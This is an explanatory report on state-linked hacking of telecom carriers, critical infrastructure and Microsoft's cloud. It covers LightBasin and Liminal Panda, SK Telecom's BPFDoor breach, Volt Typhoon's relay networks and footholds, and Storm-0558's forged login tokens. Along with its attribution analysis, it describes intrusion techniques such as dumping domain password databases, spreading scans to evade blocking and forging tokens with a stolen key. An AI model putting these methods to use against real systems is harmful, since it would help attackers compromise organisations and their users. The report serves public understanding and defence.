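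Rapid7's *BPFdoor in Telecom Networks* (2026) lists ProvideSubscriberLocation among the commands an intruder could abuse to track a phone. An intruder inside carrier A could send this command to carrier B, and it would appear to come from a legitimate partner. Unless carrier B filters such commands, it may reveal a subscriber's approximate location even though nobody has broken into its network. In the invented example above, the spy might locate number X this way even if the journalist and the official used different carriers.

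Mobile data travels between carriers over a private roaming network, with servers that other carriers must be able to reach. An intruder in one carrier can use this network to break into another directly. In October 2021 CrowdStrike described hackers who did this and called them LightBasin. According to *LIMINAL PANDA* (2021), a later revision of that account, the hackers worked from one breached carrier and tried very weak passwords, such as "huawei", on another carrier's roaming DNS server, which looks up addresses for the roaming network. Once inside, they changed the server's firewall to admit connections from five other carriers they had breached. They also replaced the program that displays the firewall's rules with a version that hid those carriers' addresses from administrators.

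The hackers sent some of their commands through the mobile network. On an infected server, they ran software that imitated network equipment and opened a data connection as if for a real subscriber's phone. A script tried to open this connection only between 2:15 and 2:45 UTC each day. CrowdStrike judged that security products were less likely to inspect this kind of traffic. Other tools could collect subscriber details, call metadata and text messages, but that doesn't show how much the hackers took.

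CrowdStrike estimated that the hackers had breached at least 13 carriers since 2019. It advised any carrier investigating such an intrusion to examine its partners' systems as well as its own, because hackers removed from one carrier can return through a partner they still have access to.

### Why CrowdStrike split LightBasin

In 2021 CrowdStrike linked LightBasin to China partly because known Chinese groups had been operating on the same network and had used the same obscure romanised Chinese, Meyers told The Washington Times (2021). In November 2024 the firm reassigned some of the activity, including the 13 carrier breaches, to a separate group it named Liminal Panda. CrowdStrike (2024) said that several groups had been active in one "highly contested" network, and that its analysts had credited LightBasin with another group's work.

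The correction also weakens the original argument. If several groups independently broke into the same valuable target, their presence there is poor evidence that they share an employer.

CrowdStrike now has high confidence that Liminal Panda collects intelligence but only low confidence that it is Chinese. Its evidence of a Chinese link includes an encryption key in romanised Chinese that probably means "wireless evaluation 507", attacks on carriers in countries that belong to China's Belt and Road investment programme, and the use of tools and rented servers that Chinese hackers favour. CrowdStrike acknowledged that none of these facts is strong evidence by itself. Yet its announcement, published on the day Meyers was to testify about the group to a US Senate subcommittee, opens by calling Liminal Panda a "China-nexus state-sponsored actor", a much firmer claim than the analysis supports.

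Similar intrusions continued in 2024. *The Covert Operator's Playbook*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, described attacks on telecom companies in Southwest Asia between February and November of that year. Unit 42 thought the activity overlapped heavily with Liminal Panda's. The hackers guessed passwords for accounts built into telecom equipment. One of their tools contained a particular subscriber's identity number and an East Asian operator's code, so Unit 42 thought location data was a likely aim, though it found no clear evidence that they had collected any. It had high confidence that the attacks were linked to a nation state but didn't name the state.

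### SK Telecom

In April 2025 hackers took 9.82 gigabytes of SIM data from SK Telecom, South Korea's largest carrier. The data covered 26.96 million subscriber identity numbers, or nearly all of its customers, according to the government's final findings reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025).

The intrusion had begun on 6 August 2021, on a management server with an internet connection. The hackers found unencrypted login details there for the carrier's central subscriber database and used them to get in. They remained in the network for more than three and a half years. Investigators checked 42,605 servers and found malware on 28 of them. The malware included 27 variants of BPFDoor, a Linux backdoor. Most backdoors either contact their operator or wait on an open port, and defenders can look for both. According to Rapid7, BPFDoor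 instead inspects passing traffic and opens a connection only when it recognises a particular sequence of bytes.

SK Telecom missed a good chance to find BPFDoor in February 2022, when a server restarted abnormally and staff reviewed only one of its six logs. The investigators concluded that the other five would have revealed the malware on the subscriber database. The company also failed to make the legally required report of the incident to the authorities.

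The stolen data included authentication keys that SK Telecom had stored unencrypted. An intruder could potentially use them to clone a SIM card and impersonate the subscriber's phone on the network, but the government found no evidence of cloning. Nobody has confirmed a theft of call records, which the company said it encrypted, according to Moon (2025) in *Who hacked South Korea’s largest telecom, and why?*. However, about two and a half years of logs were missing, so investigators could not establish what else was taken during that period. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company a record 134.8 billion won, according to TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach*.

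A Chinese link is suspected but unconfirmed. When Moon reported the case in May 2025, the investigators had not named a culprit, though a Korean academic suspected a Chinese group. Several experts pointed out that nobody had tried to extort money or commit fraud with the data, which would be odd for criminals. The Korea Times (2025) reported that BPFDoor's main user is Red Menshen, a group based in China, but that a leak of its code had made the malware poor evidence of who was responsible. The timing weakens that objection a little, because the leak reportedly happened in 2022 and BPFDoor was already on SK Telecom's subscriber database by February of that year. The attacker was therefore more likely an early user than someone who picked up the leaked code, but was not necessarily Red Menshen.

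In December 2025, government investigators reported that they had also found malware at the Korean carrier KT, a competitor of SK Telecom. They found 103 types, including BPFDoor, on 94 servers, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Liable for Penalty Fee Waiver Due to Security Lapses*.

### Singapore's carriers and Showboat

Singapore appears to have limited the damage from a similar attack. In February 2026 the government disclosed that the group UNC3886 had targeted all four of the country's major carriers: M1, SIMBA Telecom, Singtel and StarHub. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026) describes one case in which the hackers got past a firewall with a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw with no available fix. In another case they used rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

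The carriers detected the hackers and alerted the authorities. More than 100 specialists from government agencies spent over eleven months containing the intrusion. The hackers took a small amount of technical data, mainly about the networks, and gained limited access to some critical systems. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore found no evidence that they had reached customer records. If that is correct, the hackers did not steal call records, though data about the networks would help anyone planning to do so. Teo (2026), the minister responsible for cybersecurity, was more worried about sabotage. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, she warned that a deeper intrusion could have let the attacker one day cut off phone or internet services.

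Neither the agency nor the minister blamed a state for the attack. The link to China comes from the security firm Mandiant, which calls UNC3886 a "China-nexus espionage group" (Apostol, 2026, *UNC3886 Cyber Espionage Group Linked to Singapore Telecom Infrastructure Cyberattacks*).

In May 2026 the network company Lumen disclosed another Linux program, Showboat, that hackers had used against telecom companies since at least mid-2022. Showboat hides itself on a server and relays the hackers' traffic to machines not reachable from the internet. Lumen's researchers found a copy on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files people submit, rather than on a victim's system, so they could not tell how the hackers had got in. None of the service's antivirus products flagged that copy when someone uploaded it in May 2025.

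Lumen confirmed two victims, an Afghan internet provider and another in Azerbaijan, from connections to the hackers' servers. It reported no theft of call records. It also found servers with similar security certificates that had apparently communicated with machines in the United States and Ukraine. Lumen concluded that at least one group aligned with China, and probably several, was using Showboat. One clue was a server at a China Unicom address in or near Chengdu that had the same certificate as the hackers' main server. Lumen cautioned that Chinese groups now share so many tools that it is increasingly unreliable to identify the group responsible from malware alone.

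## Volt Typhoon's footholds in critical infrastructure, 2021–2026

Governments worry about Volt Typhoon mainly because they think it is preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis, whereas the groups that broke into phone carriers for call records were collecting information. From mid-2021 Volt Typhoon got into organisations on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) lists victims in sectors including communications, utilities, transport, shipping, government, IT and education.

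Microsoft and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exposed Volt Typhoon on 24 May 2023. Microsoft had medium confidence that the hackers were developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024 the US agencies said they had high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt essential services.

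### From an edge device to the control systems

The agencies described the group's methods in two joint advisories. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published the fuller one, from February 2024, as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*.

The hackers first study the organisation, including how its network is laid out and who runs it. They then exploit a flaw in an edge device. Sometimes the flaw is a zero-day, but often the owner has not installed an existing fix. Next, the hackers need an administrator's password. Some victims had stored one insecurely on the edge device. At others, the hackers exploited a second flaw to raise their privileges.

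With an administrator's password, the hackers can open a remote desktop session on the domain controller, which holds a database of every Windows network user's password hashes. Windows locks the database file while the server is running, so the hackers use a built-in backup function to take a snapshot of the disk and copy the file from there. MITRE's *Volt Typhoon* records that they saved the file in a Windows folder for temporary files, together with parts of the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. One of those parts contains what they need to decrypt the hashes. They can then guess passwords on their own computers as fast as their hardware allows, without causing any failed logins at the victim.

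Each password the hackers recover lets them log in as a real employee. Their copy of the password database goes out of date as staff leave or change their passwords, so the hackers come back for new copies. They probably copied the database from three domain controllers at one victim over four years, and twice in nine months at another.

The hackers do nearly all of this with tools already on the victim's systems, a technique called living off the land. For example, they use Wevtutil, a standard Windows tool, to extract event logs that can show which administrators use which machines. At some victims, they seem to have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. That would get around a ban on night logins, which CISA suggested in 2018 and which might have stopped many of APT10's sessions.

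Finally, the hackers look for a way into the operational technology, the computers that run equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. At one water utility, they spent nine months moving from server to server and reached one that managed the utility's virtual machines and was adjacent to the control systems. They also had access to saved remote-login settings for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. In another intrusion, they reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners reported that the group had kept footholds in some victims' networks for at least five years.

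### The Littleton utility

Most of Volt Typhoon's victims have not been publicly named. One exception is Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts, which the FBI alerted to the intrusion in November 2023. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, helped investigate and published the case in March 2025. It found that the hackers had been in the network for more than 300 days, well over the six months that the NCSC and its partners recommend as a minimum for keeping logs.

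According to Dragos, the hackers sought information about the utility's OT procedures and the layout of its grid. They did not obtain sensitive customer data, and the published account describes no interruption to power or water. The utility later redesigned its network, making what the hackers had learned less useful.

A small-town utility like Littleton's has few secrets that would interest a foreign intelligence service, so the case is good evidence that Volt Typhoon wants something other than ordinary intelligence. But it is only one case, and the hackers may have chosen Littleton for its grid, or they may have found a vulnerable device there and explored the network from there.

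### How relay networks hide an attacker

Volt Typhoon reaches its victims through relay networks of hijacked or rented devices, which hide where its traffic comes from. Most of these devices are home and small-office routers, which work well as relays because they run all day, rarely have security software and often go years without an update.

The National Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory published in April with agencies from nine other countries, describes how these networks usually work. The hacker connects to an entry point, typically a rented server. The traffic then passes through several hijacked devices and leaves through one that is usually in the same region as the target. A water company in Texas might therefore see a connection from a household in Texas. Investigators who trace it will find a router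 whose owner knows nothing about the intrusion, and they will still have to identify the previous device in the chain.

The usual defence, blocking a list of addresses that attackers have used, works badly here. The lists go out of date as new devices join the network and others drop out, which investigators call "indicator extinction". The addresses also belong to real people, so a company that blocks home connections may lock out its own staff. Some relay networks also have paying customers who use them for innocent browsing.

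A large network of hijacked routers can also stay below the thresholds that trigger automatic blocking. In a hypothetical case, an organisation blocks any address that probes more than 100 of its machines in a day. It would soon block a single computer scanning 60,000 machines. If 1,500 hijacked routers shared the same scan, each would probe only 40 machines and stay under the limit.

The National Cyber Security Centre believes that most hacking groups linked to China now use relay networks and that several groups may share one. It found evidence that Chinese security companies build and maintain them. Identifying the network behind an attack is therefore often not enough to identify the group. Five networks recur in public reports:

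| Network | Reported users | Devices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV | Several Chinese groups, most notably Volt Typhoon | Mostly outdated Cisco and Netgear routers | FBI removed the malware from US routers in an operation announced in January 2024 |
| JDY | Chinese groups, including Volt Typhoon | More than 1,500 routers and smart devices | Still active in June 2026 |
| Raptor Train | Flax Typhoon | More than 200,000 routers, cameras, storage devices and others | FBI disrupted it in September 2024 |
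| QTRouter | MSS, PLA and other customers; no public link to Volt Typhoon | Hijacked devices, commercial proxy services and rented servers | US authorities seized its domains in August 2026 |
| Silent Train | Volt Typhoon | Temporary chains of hijacked devices | Partly disrupted; the group keeps building new chains |

### The KV network and the regrowth of JDY

Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, exposed the KV network in December 2023. One part, also called KV, carried the hackers' traffic, and a second part, JDY, scanned the internet for targets. The manufacturers had stopped issuing security updates for most of the hijacked routers, so their owners could not have fixed them.

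A US court authorised the FBI to act that month, and the Justice Department announced the operation on 31 January 2024. The FBI sent hundreds of infected routers in the United States commands that deleted the malware and blocked the routers from contacting the machines that controlled the network. The block lasted only until the owner restarted the router, which was then as easy to infect as before. An affidavit published by the Justice Department shows that the government had already linked the hijacked routers to Volt Typhoon through the May 2023 advisory.

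The operation left the KV part largely defunct, but JDY recovered. JDY went quiet for about fifteen days after the December exposure, as Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* recorded, and shrank to about 650 devices in January 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 1,500, most of them in the United States, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*. It had once consisted of only two Cisco router models, but by then its operators could also infect equipment from manufacturers such as Ubiquiti, DrayTek, Linksys and the camera maker Hikvision, so a fix for one product would no longer stop them.

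JDY's malware looks for vulnerable machines but does not break into them. A central server sends each infected device a list of targets and rules for recognising particular products by their replies, and the device sends back the results. Where it can, the malware sends only the first packet of a connection and never completes it, so the program at the other end has nothing to log. Scans of Fortinet equipment increased immediately after a new flaw in it was disclosed, which suggests that the operators wanted to find vulnerable devices before their owners could install the fix.

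Most of the addresses JDY scanned belonged to the US military and associated organisations. Black Lotus Labs thinks the network still serves several Chinese groups, an inference based on JDY's past connection to KV and its choice of targets. Volt Typhoon is probably one of those groups, but a scan from JDY does not prove that Volt Typhoon was behind it.

Later findings cast doubt on one account of the group's recovery. ITPro's *The infamous Volt Typhoon hacker group is back* relayed a claim by the security firm SecurityScorecard that the group's global operations relied on a single hijacked VPN device in New Caledonia, which linked its Asian and American traffic. The device may have mattered to one network, but the whole group is unlikely to have depended on it.

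### Shared networks and the August 2026 seizure

The Chinese company Integrity Technology Group ran Raptor Train, a separate network. The FBI held the company responsible for the intrusions attributed to Flax Typhoon, a different group from Volt Typhoon. Raptor Train's targets looked much like Volt Typhoon's. Black Lotus Labs observed activity against American and Taiwanese organisations in the military, government, telecommunications and IT, among other sectors. The Justice Department reported that someone tried and failed to overwhelm the FBI's servers with junk traffic during the takedown.

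In August 2026 US authorities seized the domains behind two more Chinese platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the Department of Energy. The Justice Department (2026) attributed the platforms to QTFY, a group whose members worked for the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company. Greig's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (2026) reported that the main users were the MSS and the PLA, and that QTFY also had unnamed customers outside the Chinese government. Beijing denied the allegations, according to Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026).

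None of these accounts names Volt Typhoon as a user of the seized platforms, although the platforms' users did attack critical infrastructure. Greig mentions the group only in connection with the earlier KV takedown. Black Lotus Labs, which tracked the network for a year, wrote only that "various Chinese threat actors" had used it. Volt Typhoon could have been one of the PLA or MSS teams on the network, but nobody has published evidence of that.

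QTFY supplied a network to customers. QScan searched for vulnerable devices and infected them. Customers then connected through a specially configured router and chose a path to their target. The network also used commercial proxies and rented servers, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data From U.S. Organizations* (2026). Black Lotus Labs put more emphasis on the commercial part, finding that QTFY had bought access to a subscription service of the kind people in China use to get around internet censorship. This mixed the hackers' traffic with that of people streaming video.

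A weakness of the supplier model is that one takedown can hurt many groups at once. The FBI said that seizing the domains had made both platforms inoperable, because their software was hard-coded to use those domains to log users in and assign tasks.

### Silent Train

Volt Typhoon had meanwhile developed a method with no such central point. *Silent Train* (Black Lotus Labs, 28 October 2026) describes chains of hijacked routers, smart devices and business equipment that the group builds for a particular operation and then abandons. The researchers first saw steady activity of this kind in November 2023, shortly before the first action against KV, so Volt Typhoon was already preparing an alternative. It used the new chains more heavily after losing KV.

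According to *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026), the hackers use each chain once, to enter a single target, and build a different one if they return. Lead researcher Michael Horka told Kapko that the hackers could assemble a new chain in less than two minutes and that sessions averaged about four hours. The hackers then cleaned up the devices. By the time a defender blocks the last address in the chain, they have probably finished with it.

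The group used more than 27 classes of device and reserved certain types for certain positions in the chain. Horka compared this to "an organized inventory of capabilities". He thought the system was very hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down". The FBI could clean KV's routers because they all ran the same malware, and it could disable QTRouter by seizing a few domains. Neither approach would achieve much against chains that last a few hours.

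Footholds can last for years despite such short visits, probably because the hackers do not need to stay connected. They steal passwords, leave, and log in again when they want something. A defender who searches for an active intruder on an ordinary day may therefore find nothing, even though the hackers can still get in.

Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims over three years, including telecom carriers, defence contractors, satellite operators, MSPs, water and energy companies and universities with military ties. Unnamed sources told DiMolfetta that the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities. Nearly all the public evidence about Silent Train comes from Lumen, which sells security services based on this research. Investigations at the victims support some of it, because they uncovered the flaws that the hackers exploited. Horka cautioned that his team had not seen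 all the group's activity.

### Versa Director and other management consoles

Volt Typhoon used these chains to attack software that companies use to manage large numbers of machines. Versa Director matters most here because its users are mainly internet providers and MSPs. They use it to configure customers' SD-WANs, which are centrally controlled networks that connect an organisation's offices over ordinary internet lines. A provider can change many customers' network settings from one Versa Director server.

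In August 2024 Lumen reported that hackers had been exploiting a zero-day in Versa Director since at least 12 June. They had broken into four American organisations and one elsewhere, all internet providers, MSPs or IT companies. The flaw let them upload VersaMem, a malicious program disguised as an image. MITRE lists it as a web shell that the hackers developed for this campaign. It ran in the server's memory, where it left few traces, and captured usernames and passwords in readable form as people logged in. The hackers could have used those passwords to enter customers' networks as legitimate users.

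Lumen first attributed the campaign to Volt Typhoon with only moderate confidence. Two years later, Black Lotus Labs presented it without that qualification as one of four zero-day campaigns by the group. Public reports establish that the hackers broke into providers and stole logins that would work on customers' networks, but the reports do not identify any customer the hackers entered this way. The case is therefore firm evidence that the hackers tried to gain provider access, but much weaker evidence that they used it.

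Versa Director was not a one-off. Zorz (2026), in *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*, names the other three products in which the group exploited zero-days:

- N-able N-central, which MSPs use to monitor and control customers' computers remotely;
- Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN, which does a similar job to Versa's product;
- VeloCloud Orchestrator, another central console for SD-WANs.

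The hackers may also have used an unknown flaw in Quest KACE, a tool for managing an organisation's computers.

An intruder in a remote management console can skip many steps of the typical intrusion that the 2024 advisory described. The intruder doesn't need to search for administrators or move from machine to machine, because the console already has authority over everything it manages. It is built to send files to computers and control them remotely. At several victims, the hackers also deleted or altered logs afterwards.

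Cisco Talos' *Inside KeyDrift* (2026) gives a more detailed example, in which a group it calls UAT-11473 bypassed the login on Cisco SD-WAN controllers and installed malware called KeyDrift. According to Zorz, KeyDrift copied encryption keys that protect the traffic between an organisation's sites. Someone with both the keys and a copy of that traffic might be able to read it, and an intruder inside a carrier could be able to make that copy. Cisco Talos found that UAT-11473's infrastructure overlapped considerably with Silent Train but kept a separate name for the group. That caution is reasonable because separate groups can share infrastructure, although they are less likely to share chains that one group builds for a single use than a network for rent.

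### The evidence for prepositioning

One reason to think Volt Typhoon is preparing for disruption is its choice of targets. Water utilities, ports and small power companies hold little that a spy would normally want, but a military planner might want to disable them. The targets' locations also suggest this purpose. Black Lotus Labs found that Silent Train's activity concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas, which have bases, satellite operators and logistics networks that the US military would rely on in a Pacific war. These states also have plenty of other organisations worth attacking, so the victims' locations cannot establish whether Volt Typhoon is preparing for disruption.

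The stolen data suggests that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure, not just spy on it. Besides passwords, the hackers took diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners. An engineer could use such documents to plan an outage. They have few obvious uses in diplomacy or business, although a foreign power company might learn something from them.

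The hackers also used much of their access only to explore the network and renew their stolen passwords. Every login risks discovery. A spy who has already copied the useful files has little reason to keep taking that risk for years, but someone who wants to be able to act at a time of their choosing needs to keep the access.

The most direct but least certain evidence is an April 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials had discussed the infrastructure intrusions with an American delegation in Geneva in December 2024. The officials reportedly connected the attacks to growing US support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning. No transcript is public, and the account came from people familiar with the meeting. A press report of this kind is weak evidence by the Congressional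 Research Service's ranking. Some officials on both sides would also have had reason to want the remarks to sound like a threat.

The newer findings complicate the argument that the group is not interested in espionage. Horka told Zetter that his team had seen the hackers steal documents about military operations, and he thought their aim was both prepositioning and spying. The inference from the water and power companies still holds, but his account suggests that the group has more than one task and that the purpose of one intrusion does not reliably indicate the purpose of the next. By contrast, officials have mostly treated Salt Typhoon's intrusions into carriers as espionage.

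### China's denial

China denies any involvement. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state body, published a series of reports arguing that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang called Dark Power. It based this claim on internet addresses that security companies had associated with both groups. It also accused US intelligence agencies of inventing the link to the Chinese state to get more money and powers from Congress.

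When hackers work through relay networks, shared IP addresses are weak evidence that two intrusions are the work of the same group. Two groups can use the same hijacked router because they share a supplier or because each found the same flaw in it. Western firms that identify Volt Typhoon by the devices it uses face the same problem.

The group's behaviour is stronger evidence against the criminal theory. Ransomware gangs make money by locking files or threatening to publish them, but accounts of Volt Typhoon's intrusions mention no demand for payment. A gang would also be unlikely to spend 300 days inside a small utility and leave with information about its grid. This makes a state sponsor much more plausible, and the choice of targets around the Pacific points to China, but the evidence does not show which agency is responsible.

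### From access to damage

Published accounts document Volt Typhoon's access to office networks and, in a few cases, to control systems. None attributes a power cut, a water failure or any other physical damage to the group. To cause a serious outage, an attacker with access also has to understand the particular plant, send commands that its equipment will accept and get past safety devices that work independently of the network. Staff may also be able to run the plant by hand.

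The stolen diagrams would help with some of this, and the agencies think the group could already have done harm at certain sites. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, the hackers could, among other things, have tampered with energy and water controls and with the cooling of server rooms, which data centres also depend on. This was a judgement about what the hackers could have reached, and no one has reported an attempt.

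Some kinds of disruption would be much easier because they require no knowledge of pumps or transformers. Anyone with administrator rights can erase computers or lock out the staff. An intruder in a provider's SD-WAN console could probably disconnect many customers at once by changing their settings. Restoring the networks from backups might take days, which would roughly fit the US intelligence forecast of recoverable disruptions in a Taiwan conflict.

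The lack of any attack so far is weak evidence about whether the group could carry one out. A group saving its access for a war would avoid attacking beforehand, because an attack would reveal the access and prompt victims to remove it. Outsiders would also see no attack if the group had access but could not cause damage.

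## The Microsoft signing key stolen by Storm-0558, 2021–2023

In 2023 Storm-0558 used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to forge login tokens and read the email of senior American officials in Microsoft's cloud. Unlike Volt Typhoon, it didn't have to break into its victims' networks. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the key.

### What a token contains

At login, a user receives a token that lists the user, the issuer (the identity service that created it), the audience (the service that should accept it) and an expiry time, followed by a signature. The user's browser passes the token to the mail service, which never receives the password.

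The identity service uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to calculate the signature from the rest of the token. It publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to create one. If someone changes the user's name in a token, the old signature no longer matches.

The stolen key was an RSA key, a common type that works by raising numbers to powers and keeping the remainder after a division. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. The identity service reduces the token's text to a number, say 4. It multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. The mail service multiplies three 16s together to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the token. Anyone could work out the 7 from a number as small as 33, so real keys use numbers hundreds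 of digits long. A thief who has the private key can produce the same signatures as the identity service.

A mail service should also check that the key belongs to the issuer named in the token, and that the token is meant for the mail service. This invented example shows how a forged token would have fared in 2023:

| Part of the token | Forged content | Correct check | Outcome in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
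| User | official@agency.example | The mailbox exists | Passed |
| Audience | Business email | The token is for this service | Passed |
| Issuer | Microsoft's identity service for organisations | The signing key belongs to this issuer | Not checked |
| Expiry | One hour from now | The time has not passed | Passed |
| Signature | Made with a stolen consumer key | It matches a public key on Microsoft's list | Passed |

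A thief with the signing key can forge a token in any user's name without going through the identity service, which would have required that user's password. Sophos' *Microsoft hit by storm season* explains that signatures let services check tokens without sharing a list of the genuine ones. The drawback is that the mail service had no list to check, so it could not tell that Microsoft had never issued the forged token.

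### Why a consumer key opened business mailboxes

Microsoft runs one identity system for personal accounts, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail, and another for organisations, now called Entra ID. Each has its own signing keys. The key that Storm-0558 stole dated from 2016 and belonged to the system for personal accounts, so it should not have given access to government mailboxes.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why the company's enterprise mail system accepted a consumer signing key. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys for its consumer and enterprise systems in a combined list, because customers wanted applications that would accept both kinds of account. Any application using this list had to check for itself that the key matched the issuer. Microsoft gave developers a code library for checking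 signatures, but the library did not check the issuer. When the company's own mail developers switched to the combined list in 2022, they assumed that the library performed all the necessary checks.

If that account is right, anyone who stole the key in 2021 could not have used this flaw to read business email until 2022. Microsoft does not know when the hackers noticed the flaw, but it told the Cyber Safety Review Board that they might have found it by trial and error.

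After logging in with a forged token, the hackers requested a second token from Outlook on the web that would open the mailbox itself. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) describes another flaw that let them exchange this token for a new one, which helped them keep their access. They had scripts that used these tokens to download messages, attachments and whole conversations.

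### From an acquired company to the State Department

Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a company that made 5G technology, in April 2020. It believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, and the engineer connected from the compromised device. The hackers captured a login token and reused it to pose as the engineer. They had access between April and August 2021 and read internal documents. Microsoft thinks they were looking for information about how it managed its cloud and identity systems.

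The first known theft of email through forged tokens began on 15 May 2023. Thefts may have started earlier, but the usual logs went back only 30 days.

A State Department alert rule nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" exposed the intrusion in mid-June. The rule used the department's premium mailbox log to compare the applications opening each mailbox with the ones that normally did. CISA later recreated the email theft and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. Other customers with the log could in principle have caught them too, but the Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail.

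Microsoft first assumed that the hackers were stealing genuine tokens from infected devices. On that advice, Britain's NCSC spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, which didn't help. On 26 June Microsoft's analysts realised that the tokens were signed with a consumer key, which none of its systems used for business logins. This made the rest of the search much easier, because any business login signed with that key had to be forged.

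Microsoft gives these dates for its fixes:

- 26 June: Outlook on the web stopped exchanging old tokens for new ones.
- 27 June: it stopped accepting tokens signed with the stolen key.
- 29 June: Microsoft finished replacing the key, and revoked all the other consumer signing keys that had been valid at the time.
- 3 July: Microsoft blocked the key for the affected personal accounts, so that tokens already forged would stop working there.

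According to the Review Board's chronology, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before the discovery that hackers were using it. Microsoft's dates are more plausible. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz compared archived copies of the public key list and found that the key disappeared between 27 June and 5 July.

The hackers began phishing the same people almost as soon as Microsoft blocked the key, which suggests the block worked. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 11 July. It named the Commerce Department as a victim without warning it first.

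### Whose email the hackers read

Besides the 22 organisations, the Review Board counted 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Don Bacon, a congressman on the Armed Services Committee. Outside the United States, the hackers breached four government bodies, three companies and four educational institutions.

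The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Review Board gives no figure for other victims and says that the number taken from British organisations is unknown. Many victims could not have counted the stolen emails themselves. The Commerce Department, for example, had not bought the premium licence, so Microsoft had never collected its detailed logs. Microsoft initially told the department that the hackers had taken its data on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed that they had had access since 6 June.

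Some people ignored the warnings. Bacon thought Microsoft's email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed it without using the link, and a month later learned from the FBI that hackers had been in his account.

The choice of victims is good evidence of espionage. Some of the State Department accounts belonged to staff preparing the Secretary of State's June 2023 trip to Beijing. In July 2023, Microsoft concluded with moderate confidence that the group was based in China, partly because it worked from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Chinese time on weekdays. Google told the Review Board that it had linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the hackers who broke into Google in 2009. Those hackers also stole source code and studied how companies manage login keys. One connecting entity is weak evidence that two groups active fourteen years apart are the same, but their shared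 interest in login systems makes the link more believable.

### The Review Board's findings

The Review Board's report of April 2024 concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It especially criticized how Microsoft managed its keys. The business identity system replaced its signing keys automatically, but staff replaced the consumer keys by hand, and not often. They stopped in 2021 after a manual change was linked to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, and its certificate expired that April, but the key stayed on the list of trusted keys for another two years. Staff received no automatic alert about its age.

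The Review Board also faulted Microsoft for leaving it to a customer to discover the theft. It listed several ways in which other cloud companies could have prevented, limited or noticed such an attack:

- Google records most tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged one would have no matching record.
- Amazon Web Services has customers sign each request with a narrowly limited key, and the signature authorises only that one action.
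- Oracle gives every customer a separate pair of keys, so a stolen key would open one customer's systems at most.

These descriptions come from the companies' briefings to the Review Board. All three compete with Microsoft and had a strong incentive to present their systems well. But the designs exist, and the Review Board's argument depends only on their having been feasible.

The Review Board's most contested findings concern Microsoft's culture. The Board wrote that Microsoft had "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". The halt to key changes is strong evidence for this, because Microsoft chose to avoid another outage and then left the resulting risk in place for two years. The compromised laptop is weaker evidence, since a large company that buys many smaller ones could miss an infected device even with good procedures. The Board also cited a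 Russian intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email, disclosed in January 2024, which it had not investigated.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan for security reforms with deadlines, and that the company consider setting aside work on new features until it had made substantial progress.

### How the key was stolen

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption. On 6 September 2023 it published what it called the most probable explanation. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and automatically saved a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump. A software error had left the key in the dump. Staff had then moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging, where the engineer's compromised account could reach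 it. Microsoft said it had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

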